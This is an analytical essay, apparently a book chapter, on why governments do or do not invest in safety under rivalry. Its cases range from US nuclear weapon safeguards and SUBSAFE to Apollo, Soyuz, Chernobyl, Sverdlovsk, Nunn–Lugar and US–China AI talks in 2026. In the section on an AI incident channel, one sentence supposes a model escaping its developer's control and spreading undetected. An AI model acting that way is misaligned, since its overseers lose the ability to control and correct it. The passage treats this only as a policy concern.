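On 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling plane over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, where the explosives in its bombs also scattered plutonium. The Strategic Air Command cut back its flights of nuclear-armed bombers after Palomares and ended them after Thule.

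The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), points out that the bomber at Thule had been monitoring an early-warning radar, so an accident there could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. He argues that organizations under pressure to be ready often fail to learn from such events, because admitting a flaw hurts the people responsible for it. Stevens suggests that the flights had also become expensive and less necessary, since missiles on land and in submarines could now reach the most urgent targets. The accidents may have led the military to end a practice it already valued less, so the end of the flights may not contradict Sagan's argument.

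In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, issued numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. For a weapon to work, the explosive around its core has to go off in a carefully timed pattern. Under the one-point safety standard, if an accident sets off the explosive at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The nuclear design must meet this standard without relying on a safety device.

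Walske also set limits for faults in a warhead's components. An earlier rule had put the chance of a premature explosion at one in a million but did not say whether this was per weapon, per year or per accident. Stevens describes the calculation that worried Walske. If the rule meant one in a million per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 weapons would carry a total risk of roughly

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100.

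The new limit for ordinary storage and handling was one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, which brought the total down to

10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/100,000.

The limit for a weapon stayed at one in a million per accident, such as a fire or a crash. Walske's office told the Atomic Energy Commission that meeting the standard should not add to the time or cost of developing weapons.

Sandia did put more effort into safety. Tom Brumleve, one of its engineers, had written a memo, "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", in which he complained that far more people worked on making sure the weapons would go off than on making sure they wouldn't. Managers recalled the memo and kept a single copy on file, but it started an argument inside the laboratory. In 1968 Sandia created a department for the safety of weapon designs. *Turning Point*, a set of slides from the laboratory (Ullrich, 2017),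 likewise places the new organization after Palomares and the new standards.

By 1972 the engineers had a design that could meet the limit for accidents. Two "strong links" block the electrical path to the detonators. One opens the path only for a coded signal from the crew, and the other only for the motion of a real flight. Tests suggested that each would fail in an accident less than once in a thousand times. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

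1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs in order to detonate. It is designed to break early in a fire so that the weapon cannot go off.

The first bomb with this system entered service in 1977. Some of these bombs went to NATO on aging F-4 aircraft that could not send the coded signal in flight. To keep the planes ready, the Air Force bypassed the strong link that needed this signal while they stood on alert, according to Stevens, who had wanted the ground crew to give the signal later in the launch sequence. By the laboratory's figures, leaving out one of the two links could make an accidental explosion a thousand times more likely.

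### Sixteen years for the older bombs

New designs did not make the thousands of weapons already in service any safer. By the end of 1973 Bob Peurifoy, Sandia's director of weapon development, had concluded that the older bombs carried by aircraft were a serious risk. Some of Sandia's vice presidents opposed refitting them. They argued that asking for a refit would suggest that Sandia's work had been imperfect, that newer bombs would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. Another vice president, Glenn Fowler, still wrote to the government in November 1974 to recommend refitting or retiring seven types of weapon and replacing four more over the next decade, and keeping the older ones off alert except where national security absolutely required it.

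Stevens describes the response as mostly delay, in the form of a separate safety study for each weapon. In April 1980 Sandia's president told a House committee that the budget left out the money requested for the improvements. A presidential task group found in 1985 that the means of making the stockpile safer had been known since 1973 but that modifications had begun only in 1984.

Five years later, three physicists led by Sidney Drell reviewed the stockpile for Congress. Their report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990), found that 52 percent of American weapons had the modern electrical safety system, but only 25 percent had insensitive high explosive, which is very unlikely to go off in a crash or fire. The improvement program had given priority to producing new weapons. New three-dimensional computer calculations had also shown that, for some warheads, an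 accidental nuclear explosion was more likely than experts had believed.

The panel paid particular attention to the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert. Since 1974 engineers had warned that an engine fire or a collision on the runway could spread plutonium or set off a nuclear explosion. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the danger became public.

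Under the coding rules for elites, this looks like a split over the rival. Sandia's engineers considered the hazard serious but had no veto. The Pentagon put readiness and new weapons first, and it held two of the three seats on the council that decided safety questions. The Energy Department held the third, but it had no permanent official in the responsible post for more than three years before October 1990. The gap between the amount requested in 1980 and the amount budgeted is also a sign of open disagreement. The theory predicts delay, which is what happened. This is only modest support, because delay is always easy to predict and some officials may simply have thought the risk was small.

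The theory also expects leaders who fear the rival and think the hazard small to choose capability over safety, as the Navy did in 1983. Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional explosive, so it makes a warhead heavier. To use it on the new Trident II missile, the Navy could have accepted seven warheads per missile instead of eight, a range about 10 percent shorter, or a modest cut in explosive yield. It kept the conventional explosive because it wanted the full range and judged the safety benefit to be minor on isolated submarine bases. The House Armed Services Committee's panel wanted the government to reopen the question now that the Cold War was ending, though it did not say that the Navy had been wrong.

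Production plants came under the same pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says* reports that Representative Ron Wyden blamed the Reagan administration's weapons buildup for "a failed safety program" in warhead factories.

Some experts thought that critics overstated the danger. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder called the weapons' safety record remarkably good and noted that their nuclear safety record was perfect. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds. *The President and the Bomb* counts 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a 1 in 20 chance that none of them caused one. The perfect record therefore cannot rule out a risk 90,000 times Walske's limit, and it is even weaker evidence if some of the weapons had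 no nuclear core inside.

Cost is a better argument for moving slowly. The Los Alamos Study Group, which is critical of the weapons laboratories, argues in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that a dollar spent on upgrading weapons buys far less safety than one spent on other federal safety programs. By its account, much of the progress in resolving the Drell panel's concerns came from retiring old weapons. If so, a large refit in the 1980s might have been poor value. But taking the most dangerous weapons off alert in 1974, as Fowler had suggested, would have cost little, and the government did not do it until 1990.

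### Submarines after Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the American submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. It was the first of a new class that was faster and quieter than its predecessors and could dive deeper. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew then tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the pipes froze and blocked the flow.

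The Navy already had a warning. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that testing not delay the ship. Fourteen percent of those were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine.

After the loss, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, giving up some military performance while it looked for the cause. In June 1963 it created SUBSAFE, a program meant only to keep water out and make sure a submarine in trouble can surface. Anyone who works on a part that matters for those aims must sign a record of what they did and how they tested it. The Navy will not certify the submarine without that record, however good the work was. One office sets the technical rules, a second manages the schedule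 and budget, and a third audits the work, so a manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement alone.

The usual evidence for SUBSAFE is that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963 but only one in the next 40 years. That one, the Scorpion in 1968, was not SUBSAFE-certified. Only three of the 16 earlier losses came after 1945 (Lloyd, 2006, *SUBSAFE*), so the fair baseline is the postwar rate of one loss every six years, rather than the rate since 1915 of one every three.

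Even that comparison makes the program look too effective. Of those three submarines, the Cochino sank after a battery explosion and the Stickleback after a collision, and SUBSAFE doesn't cover fires or navigation. That leaves one relevant loss in the 18 years from 1946 to 1963 and none among certified submarines in the next 40. If such losses happened at random once every 18 years on average, there would be about an 11 percent chance of seeing none in 40 years. The numbers are consistent with a successful program but cannot prove that it worked. The discovery that hundreds of joints were probably bad, and the rules that followed, are better evidence.

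SUBSAFE also nearly decayed. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy ordered the first review in 1984, without another sinking to prompt it, and set up an independent safety office the following year. SUBSAFE is the theory's clearest success as a case of a shock followed by a lasting response. Naval officers and Congress agreed on what had gone wrong, and the Navy controlled its shipyards and contractors well enough to impose the remedy.

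The Soviet navy was hurrying to catch up with the United States, which sent its first submarine with nuclear ballistic missiles on patrol in November 1960. K-19, the Soviet counterpart, went to sea with a reactor that had no backup cooling system. On 4 July 1961 one of its coolant pipes failed in the North Atlantic, and crewmen went into the reactor compartment to build a cooling system. They prevented a meltdown, but eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks.

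The navy replaced K-19's damaged reactors, put the submarine back into service and reportedly added backup cooling to similar submarines. But serious accidents continued. A leak of radioactive gas on K-27 killed nine men in 1968, a fire on K-19 killed 28 in 1972, and a reactor explosion during refueling killed ten at Chazhma Bay in 1985. The Soviet state built more nuclear submarines than the United States did, so it had the resources to build them more carefully. The repairs after 1961 fit the prediction of a jump in safety effort, but the later accidents suggest the jump was small.

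American naval reactors have no comparable record of fatal accidents, for a reason that dates from well before 1963. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the naval reactor program from its beginnings until 1982, holding posts in both the Navy and the civilian atomic energy agency. He imposed strict rules on design and training from the start, and few people could overrule him. No one with similar authority protected safety at a US Army reactor in Idaho, where an accident killed three men in January 1961.

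### The race to the Moon

On 27 January 1967 three American astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, died in a fire during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA had filled their Apollo capsule with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. The cabin contained a lot of flammable material, and the hatch opened inward, so the pressure from the fire held it shut. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel.

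President Kennedy had promised a moon landing by the end of the decade, and the schedule was tight. In late 1965 the director of the Apollo program, Samuel Phillips, had criticized the company building the capsule for delays, rising costs and poor workmanship, so managers knew the work was rushed. They did not anticipate the fire, partly because American astronauts had breathed pure oxygen on every earlier flight without a disaster. The managers feared losing the race, underestimated the hazard and had the means to move fast, and the theory predicts haste under these conditions.

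After the fire, NASA fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced most of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air for launch. The first crewed flight, due in February 1967, took place in October 1968, twenty months late. Early estimates put the direct cost of the changes in the tens of millions of dollars, at a time when Apollo was spending almost $3 billion a year. Paying the workforce through the delay cost much more. However, NASA could not have reached the Moon much sooner with the old capsule, because the Saturn V rocket did not fly until November 1967 and the lunar lander did not fly until January 1968.

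The redesign probably helped the United States win, because a second fire, in space, could have ended the program. In terms of the algebra at the start, safety work prevented more setbacks than it caused. But NASA still took risks. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the Moon on only the third flight of the Saturn V, partly because the lander was late and partly because intelligence reports suggested that the Soviets might send a crew around the Moon first.

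The Soviet program had a disaster three months after the Apollo fire. Americans had flown ten crewed Gemini missions since the last Soviet crew went up in March 1965, and Soviet leaders wanted a success for the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. Three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft had all gone wrong. Officials launched Soyuz 1 anyway on 23 April 1967, with Vladimir Komarov aboard. A solar panel failed to open, and the next day the parachutes failed and Komarov died. Controllers had already canceled the launch of a second Soyuz. Later inspection suggested that its parachutes would have failed the same way.

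The Soviet Union then responded much as NASA had. It redesigned the parachute system, flew several more uncrewed tests and waited 18 months before launching another crew. Both countries had hurried for the same reasons, and both paused crewed flights for about as long. This is good evidence for the theory, because one was a democracy and the other a dictatorship, but they had similar ratings on the three factors, at least for this decision.

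### What the Soviet state did not spend

Common Western estimates put Soviet military spending at around 15 percent of the economy in the country's last decades. A state that could raise that much for its military could surely have afforded better reactors and air filters.

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had two dangerous features. The nuclear reaction could speed up when the cooling water turned to steam. The control rods, which operators lower to stop the reaction, had graphite sections at their lower ends that could briefly increase it. During a test, the operators pushed the reactor into an unstable state, and when they tried to shut it down, the rods probably made the surge worse. The reactor had no strong containment building to hold in the radioactivity.

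Specialists had seen signs of both faults. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad partly melted, and in 1983 tests at a plant in Lithuania revealed the problem with the rods. An international advisory group concluded in 1992 that the designers had known about the problem and proposed changes but had not made them. After the disaster the Soviet government altered the rods and fuel in its other reactors of this type fairly quickly, so a lack of money or skill had not been the obstacle.

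The three factors explain this only if the top leaders thought the danger was small, which they may well have. At a Politburo meeting in July 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev complained that scientists and ministers had told the leadership for thirty years that nuclear power was safe. The ministry responsible for the design was also largely responsible for judging it. But rivalry with the United States had little direct part in the decision. The design descended from reactors that made plutonium for weapons, and planners liked it because Soviet factories could supply it cheaply and in large numbers.

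The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is more of a problem for the theory. In April 1979 a military laboratory there released a plume of anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons but was secretly breaking it, partly because some officials assumed the Americans were too. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that almost all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

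An accident that killed dozens of civilians should have raised the leaders' estimate of the hazard, and they had the power to respond. According to Alibek, the program moved its anthrax production to a remote site in Kazakhstan and kept growing. Moving away from a big city was a safety measure of a kind, but the state put far more effort into hiding the accident than into preventing another.

### Secrecy as a rival explanation

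These cases might fit a simpler rule, that governments fix dangers outsiders know about and neglect those they can keep secret. Secrecy can deprive leaders of information, as it may have done before Chernobyl. It can also protect fully informed leaders, who face no consequences for an accident that nobody hears about. This protection seems to have mattered more at Sverdlovsk than any lack of information. Secrecy also hurt the victims there directly, since local doctors had to treat a disease whose source the army would not disclose.

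The rule also fits some American cases. The SRAM-A stayed on alert through sixteen years of classified warnings and came off alert soon after the warnings became public. No one could hide the loss of Thresher or the Apollo fire, and Congress held hearings on both. Even the Soviet government had to announce Komarov's death because he was famous, and the Soyuz program paused for a year and a half.

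The coded locks do not fit the prediction, because the studies behind them were secret and the government still acted quickly. Apollo before the fire does not fit either. It was one of the most public programs in history, but NASA still rushed, and publicity could not draw attention to a danger that almost nobody had noticed.

Part of this disagreement is about where to begin the explanation. If secrecy kept the Politburo ignorant of the reactor's faults, it caused the mistaken belief, and that belief explains the low spending. In the anthrax case, secrecy changes what leaders stand to lose from an accident they already know about, an effect that the three factors leave out.

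### The historical scorecard

The table compares the two explanations. "Hazard rises" means that an accident gave leaders good reason to take the hazard more seriously. The secrecy rule predicts a prompt response to a danger that outsiders know about, but not to a hidden one.

| Episode | Leaders' beliefs | Elites and capacity | Prediction | What happened | Three factors | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
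| Coded locks, 1962 | both dangers high | agree, strong | lasting safety spending | locks on NATO weapons, later improved | hit | miss |
| New bomb designs after Palomares and Thule | hazard rises | agree, strong | jump in spending | stricter limits and a safer design, but no new budget | mixed | hit |
| Older bombs, 1974–1990 | hazard high for some | divided, strong | delay | half the stockpile modernized by 1990 | hit | hit |
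| Trident II warhead, 1983 | rival high, hazard low | agree, strong | capability before safety | Navy kept the more dangerous explosive | hit | hit |
| Submarines after Thresher | hazard rises | agree, strong | jump in spending | SUBSAFE | hit | hit |
| K-19 after 1961 | hazard rises | agree, strong | jump in spending | repairs, then more accidents | mixed | mixed |
| Apollo before the fire | rival high, hazard low | agree, strong | haste | unsafe capsule and a tight schedule | hit | miss |
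| Apollo after the fire | hazard rises | agree, strong | jump in spending | redesign and a 20-month delay | hit | hit |
| Soyuz before the crash | rival high, hazard low | agree, strong | haste | launch after three failed tests | hit | hit |
| Soyuz after the crash | hazard rises | agree, strong | jump in spending | redesign and an 18-month pause | hit | hit |
| Chernobyl's design before 1986 | hazard low | agree, strong | little safety spending | known faults left in place | hit | hit |
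| Sverdlovsk after 1979 | hazard rises | agree, strong | jump in spending | cover-up and a growing program | miss | hit |

Each explanation has nine hits out of twelve. The three factors have two mixed results and one miss, while secrecy has one mixed result and two misses. A reasonable amendment would be that an accident sharply increases safety spending only if people outside the program learn of it. That would turn Sverdlovsk into a hit, but because the amendment is based on Sverdlovsk, only new cases can test it.

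These scores are less trustworthy than a real forecast because anyone rating the cases already knows how they ended. The Soviet ratings are especially uncertain. If the generals responsible for Sverdlovsk never came to see the hazard as serious, the theory predicted no jump and the case is not a miss, but inferring their beliefs from what they did would be circular. Eleven of the twelve episodes have the same rating for elites, so the table provides little evidence about the effect of elite division. No episode has weak capacity, so the prediction about promises that exceed spending remains untested.

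The choice of cases also biases the test. Historians write about programs that had famous accidents, so a list drawn from their books will make safety spending seem to follow accidents more often than it does. Rickover's reactors are missing from the table because they had no famous accident, though he insisted on safety for decades during the same rivalry. A fairer test would rate the safety effort of every nuclear submarine class, or every crewed spacecraft, before looking at its accidents.

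Even so, the pattern is probably real, and it isn't always a sign of failure. Suppose leaders think there is a 90 percent chance that a program's annual risk of a serious accident is 1 in 1,000, and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10. If an accident happens in the first year, they should become about 92 percent sure that the risk is 1 in 10, and a sudden increase in spending is then sensible.

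It is harder to excuse how often less harmful warnings had come first. The Navy had found bad joints in Thresher, three Soyuz tests had failed, a reactor like Chernobyl's had partly melted, and Sandia had warned in writing about the older bombs. The officials in charge had the information they needed or could have asked for it, and in each case acting on it would have meant a delay.

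## When a state pays for its rival's safety

The officials who put locks on bombs and rebuilt spacecraft were protecting their own people from their own programs. Spending on a rival's safety is a harder test of whether leaders care about the hazard. Leaders who cared only about the rival threat would never do it, since they would welcome an accident that set the rival back, so a government that does it must be giving some weight to the hazard.

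The benchmark can show how much weight it needs. Suppose each dollar of help lowers the chance of a disaster by *h*, and the disaster would cost the donor *L*. The dollar also strengthens the rival, which does the donor *r* dollars of harm. With *λ* for the economic damage of taxation, as before, the help is worth giving if

*h* × *L* > 1 + *λ* + *r*.

Suppose a stolen bomb exploding in an American city would cost $1 trillion, and *λ* is 0.3. If strengthening the rival does no harm, a $400 million program pays for itself by lowering the chance of such an explosion by about 1 in 1,900. If *r* is 2, it has to lower the chance by about 1 in 760, so rivalry makes the program harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. However, a selfish government has no reason to pay to prevent an accident whose damage would stay inside its rival's borders.

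### What Washington told Moscow about its locks

In December 1962, six months after Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, told an arms control symposium in Michigan about American measures against unauthorized use. He evidently hoped that Moscow would hear of them and do the same. The United States let the Soviet Union know that such locks existed and what they were for, but kept the designs secret, since knowing how a lock works may help someone defeat it.

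The Soviet Union built its own locks. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, concluded in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that Soviet safeguards against unauthorized launch were stricter than American ones. It is hard to say how much the American hints contributed, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to distrust officers with nuclear weapons.

In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to keep improving its safeguards and to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They would send urgent messages over the hotline they had set up in 1963. The agreement did not require either government to give the other money or designs.

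One objection to sharing more was that safer weapons are more usable. A government can keep a bomb assembled, near the front and on alert if it trusts the bomb not to go off by accident or without orders. For example, a state might have 100 bombs stored in pieces, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of exploding by accident. If it installs good locks and therefore puts the bombs on alert, where the chance is 1 in 1 million each, the total risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, even though the locks work. This argument, another case of risk compensation, was a weak one against helping the Soviet Union of the 1970s, which already had many weapons on alert, but a better one against helping a new nuclear power.

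Pakistan was such a case. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 on securing Pakistan's arsenal but had decided against providing coded locks, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials feared that American locks would contain a hidden off switch. Harold Agnew, who had helped bring the locks to the US government's attention, thought the secrecy was nonsense and believed any country with nuclear weapons should get them.

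Even a willing state may be unable to make its rival safer. Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, argues that complex safety technologies depend on know-how that specialists pass on by working together. A state can explain the idea of a lock in a speech, but teaching a rival to build a good one takes years of contact between laboratories.

### How Congress came to pay

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners held Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and tried to take power. The coup collapsed within days, but the country had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons, some of them in republics about to become independent. Les Aspin and Sam Nunn, the Democrats who chaired the House and Senate armed services committees, proposed moving $1 billion from the defense budget to aid for the Soviet Union, most of it humanitarian.

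They dropped the plan in mid-November. The United States was coming out of a recession, and a surprise result in a Pennsylvania Senate election had just convinced many members that voters wanted them to focus on problems at home. President George H. W. Bush's administration gave the plan little support.

Nunn tried again with a narrower proposal, joined by Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, and his colleagues had just studied what might happen to Soviet weapons if the state fell apart. Carter briefed the two senators, who invited colleagues from both parties to breakfast to hear the argument. On 25 November the Senate approved their amendment by 86 votes to 8.

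The new version let the Pentagon transfer up to $400 million from money it already had, so nobody had to vote for new spending. The money was for transporting, storing and destroying weapons, and a separate $100 million was for moving humanitarian aid. The president had to certify that each recipient was committed to conditions such as obeying arms control agreements. American companies would get much of the work. Under the coding scheme, the first attempt failed because of disagreement over the remedy. Nunn and Lugar resolved the disagreement in less than two weeks by changing the remedy.

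Spending the money took much longer. The Pentagon had to take it from other programs and negotiate with newly formed governments. Authority to transfer part of the early money expired before anyone used it.

### What the money bought

By common estimates, the Pentagon's program cost $8 billion to $9 billion over its first two decades, and related programs at the Energy and State Departments roughly doubled the total. Lugar's office, which kept a scorecard, credited the program toward the end of the work in Russia with helping to deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads, destroy about 900 ICBMs and more than 30 missile submarines, and improve security at 24 weapons storage sites. Deactivating a warhead meant removing it from its missile or bomber, and Russia dismantled the warheads itself.

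In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for more than 20 bombs, from a poorly guarded warehouse in Kazakhstan to Tennessee. In a much larger deal, Russia diluted 500 tons of such uranium for American power stations. That deal doesn't belong in the total spent on a rival's safety, because it was a commercial purchase of fuel the United States needed.

These results are impressive, but many are weak evidence that a state will pay for a rival's *safety*. Destroying a missile pointed at you makes *r* negative. William Perry, a later defense secretary, called the program "defense by other means". Even a leader who thought only about the rival would have had a reason to fund it. Russia also had to destroy many of the missiles under an arms treaty, so some of the money paid for work that would have happened anyway.

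Rich Kelly's *The Nunn-Lugar Act* (1996), a briefing for the libertarian Cato Institute, made the related complaint that American help freed Russia's own money for modernizing its forces. This is plausible for missiles that Russia was obliged to scrap. It is less plausible for guards and fences, because in the 1990s the Russian government often failed to pay its guards and would probably have left the fences as they were.

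Storage security in Russia is the best evidence that a state will pay for its rival's safety, because the weapons stayed in Russian hands and the United States paid to keep them secure there. Washington also encouraged Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus to send more than 3,000 strategic warheads to Russia, a transfer they completed in 1996. The structural realist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep its own deterrent against Russia, but American officials considered four nuclear successors to the Soviet Union more dangerous than one large one, even though that one was their old rival.

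### How it ended with Russia

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement governing the program. It was richer by then and disliked giving foreigners access to sensitive sites. President Obama offered to update the terms, but the agreement expired in June 2013. Work on nuclear materials continued under a narrower agreement. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Congress restricted the remaining money, and that December Russian officials told the Americans they would refuse most further help with nuclear security inside Russia.

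Rivalry increased just as access disappeared, so either could be the explanation, but the order of events helps to separate them. Russia first refused more than a year before it annexed Crimea, while American leaders still wanted to pay, so lost access explains that refusal better. The congressional restrictions of 2014 look more like the result of a split over Russia.

In the earlier cases, the three factors describe only the state that spends. When a state pays for its rival's safety, the rival also has to agree. In 1992 Russia was so poor that it let American contractors into its bases, but twenty years later it had enough money to refuse.

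### Paying for China's safety before 2026

Cooperation with China is a harder test than Nunn–Lugar of whether a state will pay for its rival's safety, because China was rising, while Russia in the 1990s was weak. From 1995 to 1998, American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding and accounting for nuclear materials. The exchange stopped after a House committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Contact resumed later, and in March 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security training center in Beijing. China paid for the buildings and the United States supplied equipment. The sums were tiny compared with Nunn–Lugar, but an American government can evidently spend money on the safety of a rival that is gaining on it.

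The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks.

### The arrangement of September 2026

The Trump administration restarted AI talks with China through its trade negotiators. In July 2026, Asia Times reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. The first discussion took place in New York in September, during trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to CCTV News. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* says officials there discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of potential threats.

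Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council as promising it "in November 2026". Neither statement commits anyone to slow down. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

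Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the same article, Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

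Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted more detail about incidents. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (*What the US–China AI Dialogue Will Discuss in November*) reprints an article from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account expected the two sides to use the next round to work on a shared definition of "major risk", which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a side fails to report. As of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

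### Did the dialogue meet?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, and Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. In remarks quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he applied this first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a narrower phrase that would exempt a great deal.

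It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue held its own session by the end of November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation could generously be counted as the promised exchange. But AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) describes few concrete results and mentions no separate session. On 24 November, the photo caption on an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

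The announcements include no sum of money. Under the counting rules, the arrangement adds nothing to either country's safety investment until a government publishes a budget or a number of staff. A new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day the presidents met. Bessent saw no contradiction, because he wanted both the safeguards and for American companies to keep their lead, which he considered the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

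### A collapsing rival and a close one

| | Soviet Union, late 1991 | Russia, 2012–2014 | China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival threat, as American leaders saw it | falling fast | rising, then high | high |
| Hazard, as they saw it | high after the coup | still serious | Bessent concerned, Trump mostly dismissive |
| American elites | split over the remedy, then agreed | increasingly split over the rival | split over the rival, at least in public statements |
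| Money | secure | secure | secure |
| Access to the rival's technology | conditional | mostly lost | lacking |
| Result | $400 million, slowly spent | program ended in stages | talks and a channel, no announced money |

The first column fits the prediction that spending jumps after a shock, and the delays fit the weak access. The last column fits the prediction of talk without money, but it also fits the simpler theory that states won't be generous to close rivals. China's models trail the best American ones by only months on most estimates, although Bessent thinks its chips are many years behind. The two cases differ in so many ways that we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

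Money would also buy less in China. Russia needed cash for fences and wages, and American inspectors could count the missiles it cut up. China can pay for its own testing. It might want knowledge from the United States, but a method for making a model follow instructions reliably would probably also make that model more useful to an army. The old worry about making a rival's weapons more usable is therefore stronger here than it was for locks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues, 2025) concludes that research on verifying what the other side does, and on shared protocols, may be suitable for cooperation.

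An incident channel gives away less, but a government has to be willing to use it. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion, when Swedish instruments had already detected the radiation. A model that escapes its developer's control may go undetected abroad. To warn its main rival, the government would have to admit a failure, perhaps before knowing how serious it was, and the rival might use the news to attack or to catch up. The government has the most reason to send a warning when the model is already spreading across the border, or when the rival might mistake the model's actions for a deliberate attack.

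## The United States, 2023 to 2026

An incident channel with China is useful only if someone in the American government can tell when a model has gone wrong. The Commerce Department's testing center is best placed to do this. Since 2023 it has had three names, several directors and two different missions, but its funding has hardly changed. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 and the same for fiscal 2026. A good explanation of American safety investment has to account for both the frequent changes and the flat budget.

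### Worried leaders who asked for little

President Biden's officials took both dangers seriously. In October 2022 they restricted chip sales to China, at a cost to American companies, and a year later they ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

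Congress was less committed. It provided the first $10 million in March 2024 but did not agree to Biden's request for almost $50 million for the following year. Committees in both chambers approved bills to write the institute into law. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and other organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, urged Congress to pass such legislation, but neither bill became law. Many Republicans saw the institute as a step toward regulation, and their party's platform that July promised to repeal Biden's AI order. In the coding scheme, this is a split over the remedy.

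The split explains why Congress gave $10 million instead of $50 million, but not why a worried administration asked for only $50 million. In the worked example, leaders who put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent would want to spend about $2.7 billion, or $270 million a year over a decade. Biden's officials may have asked for what they thought Congress would accept, or seen the institute as a standards office that needed a few dozen experts.

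### A new name after DeepSeek

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, a week before the stock market reacted, so fear of DeepSeek cannot have caused the revocation. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

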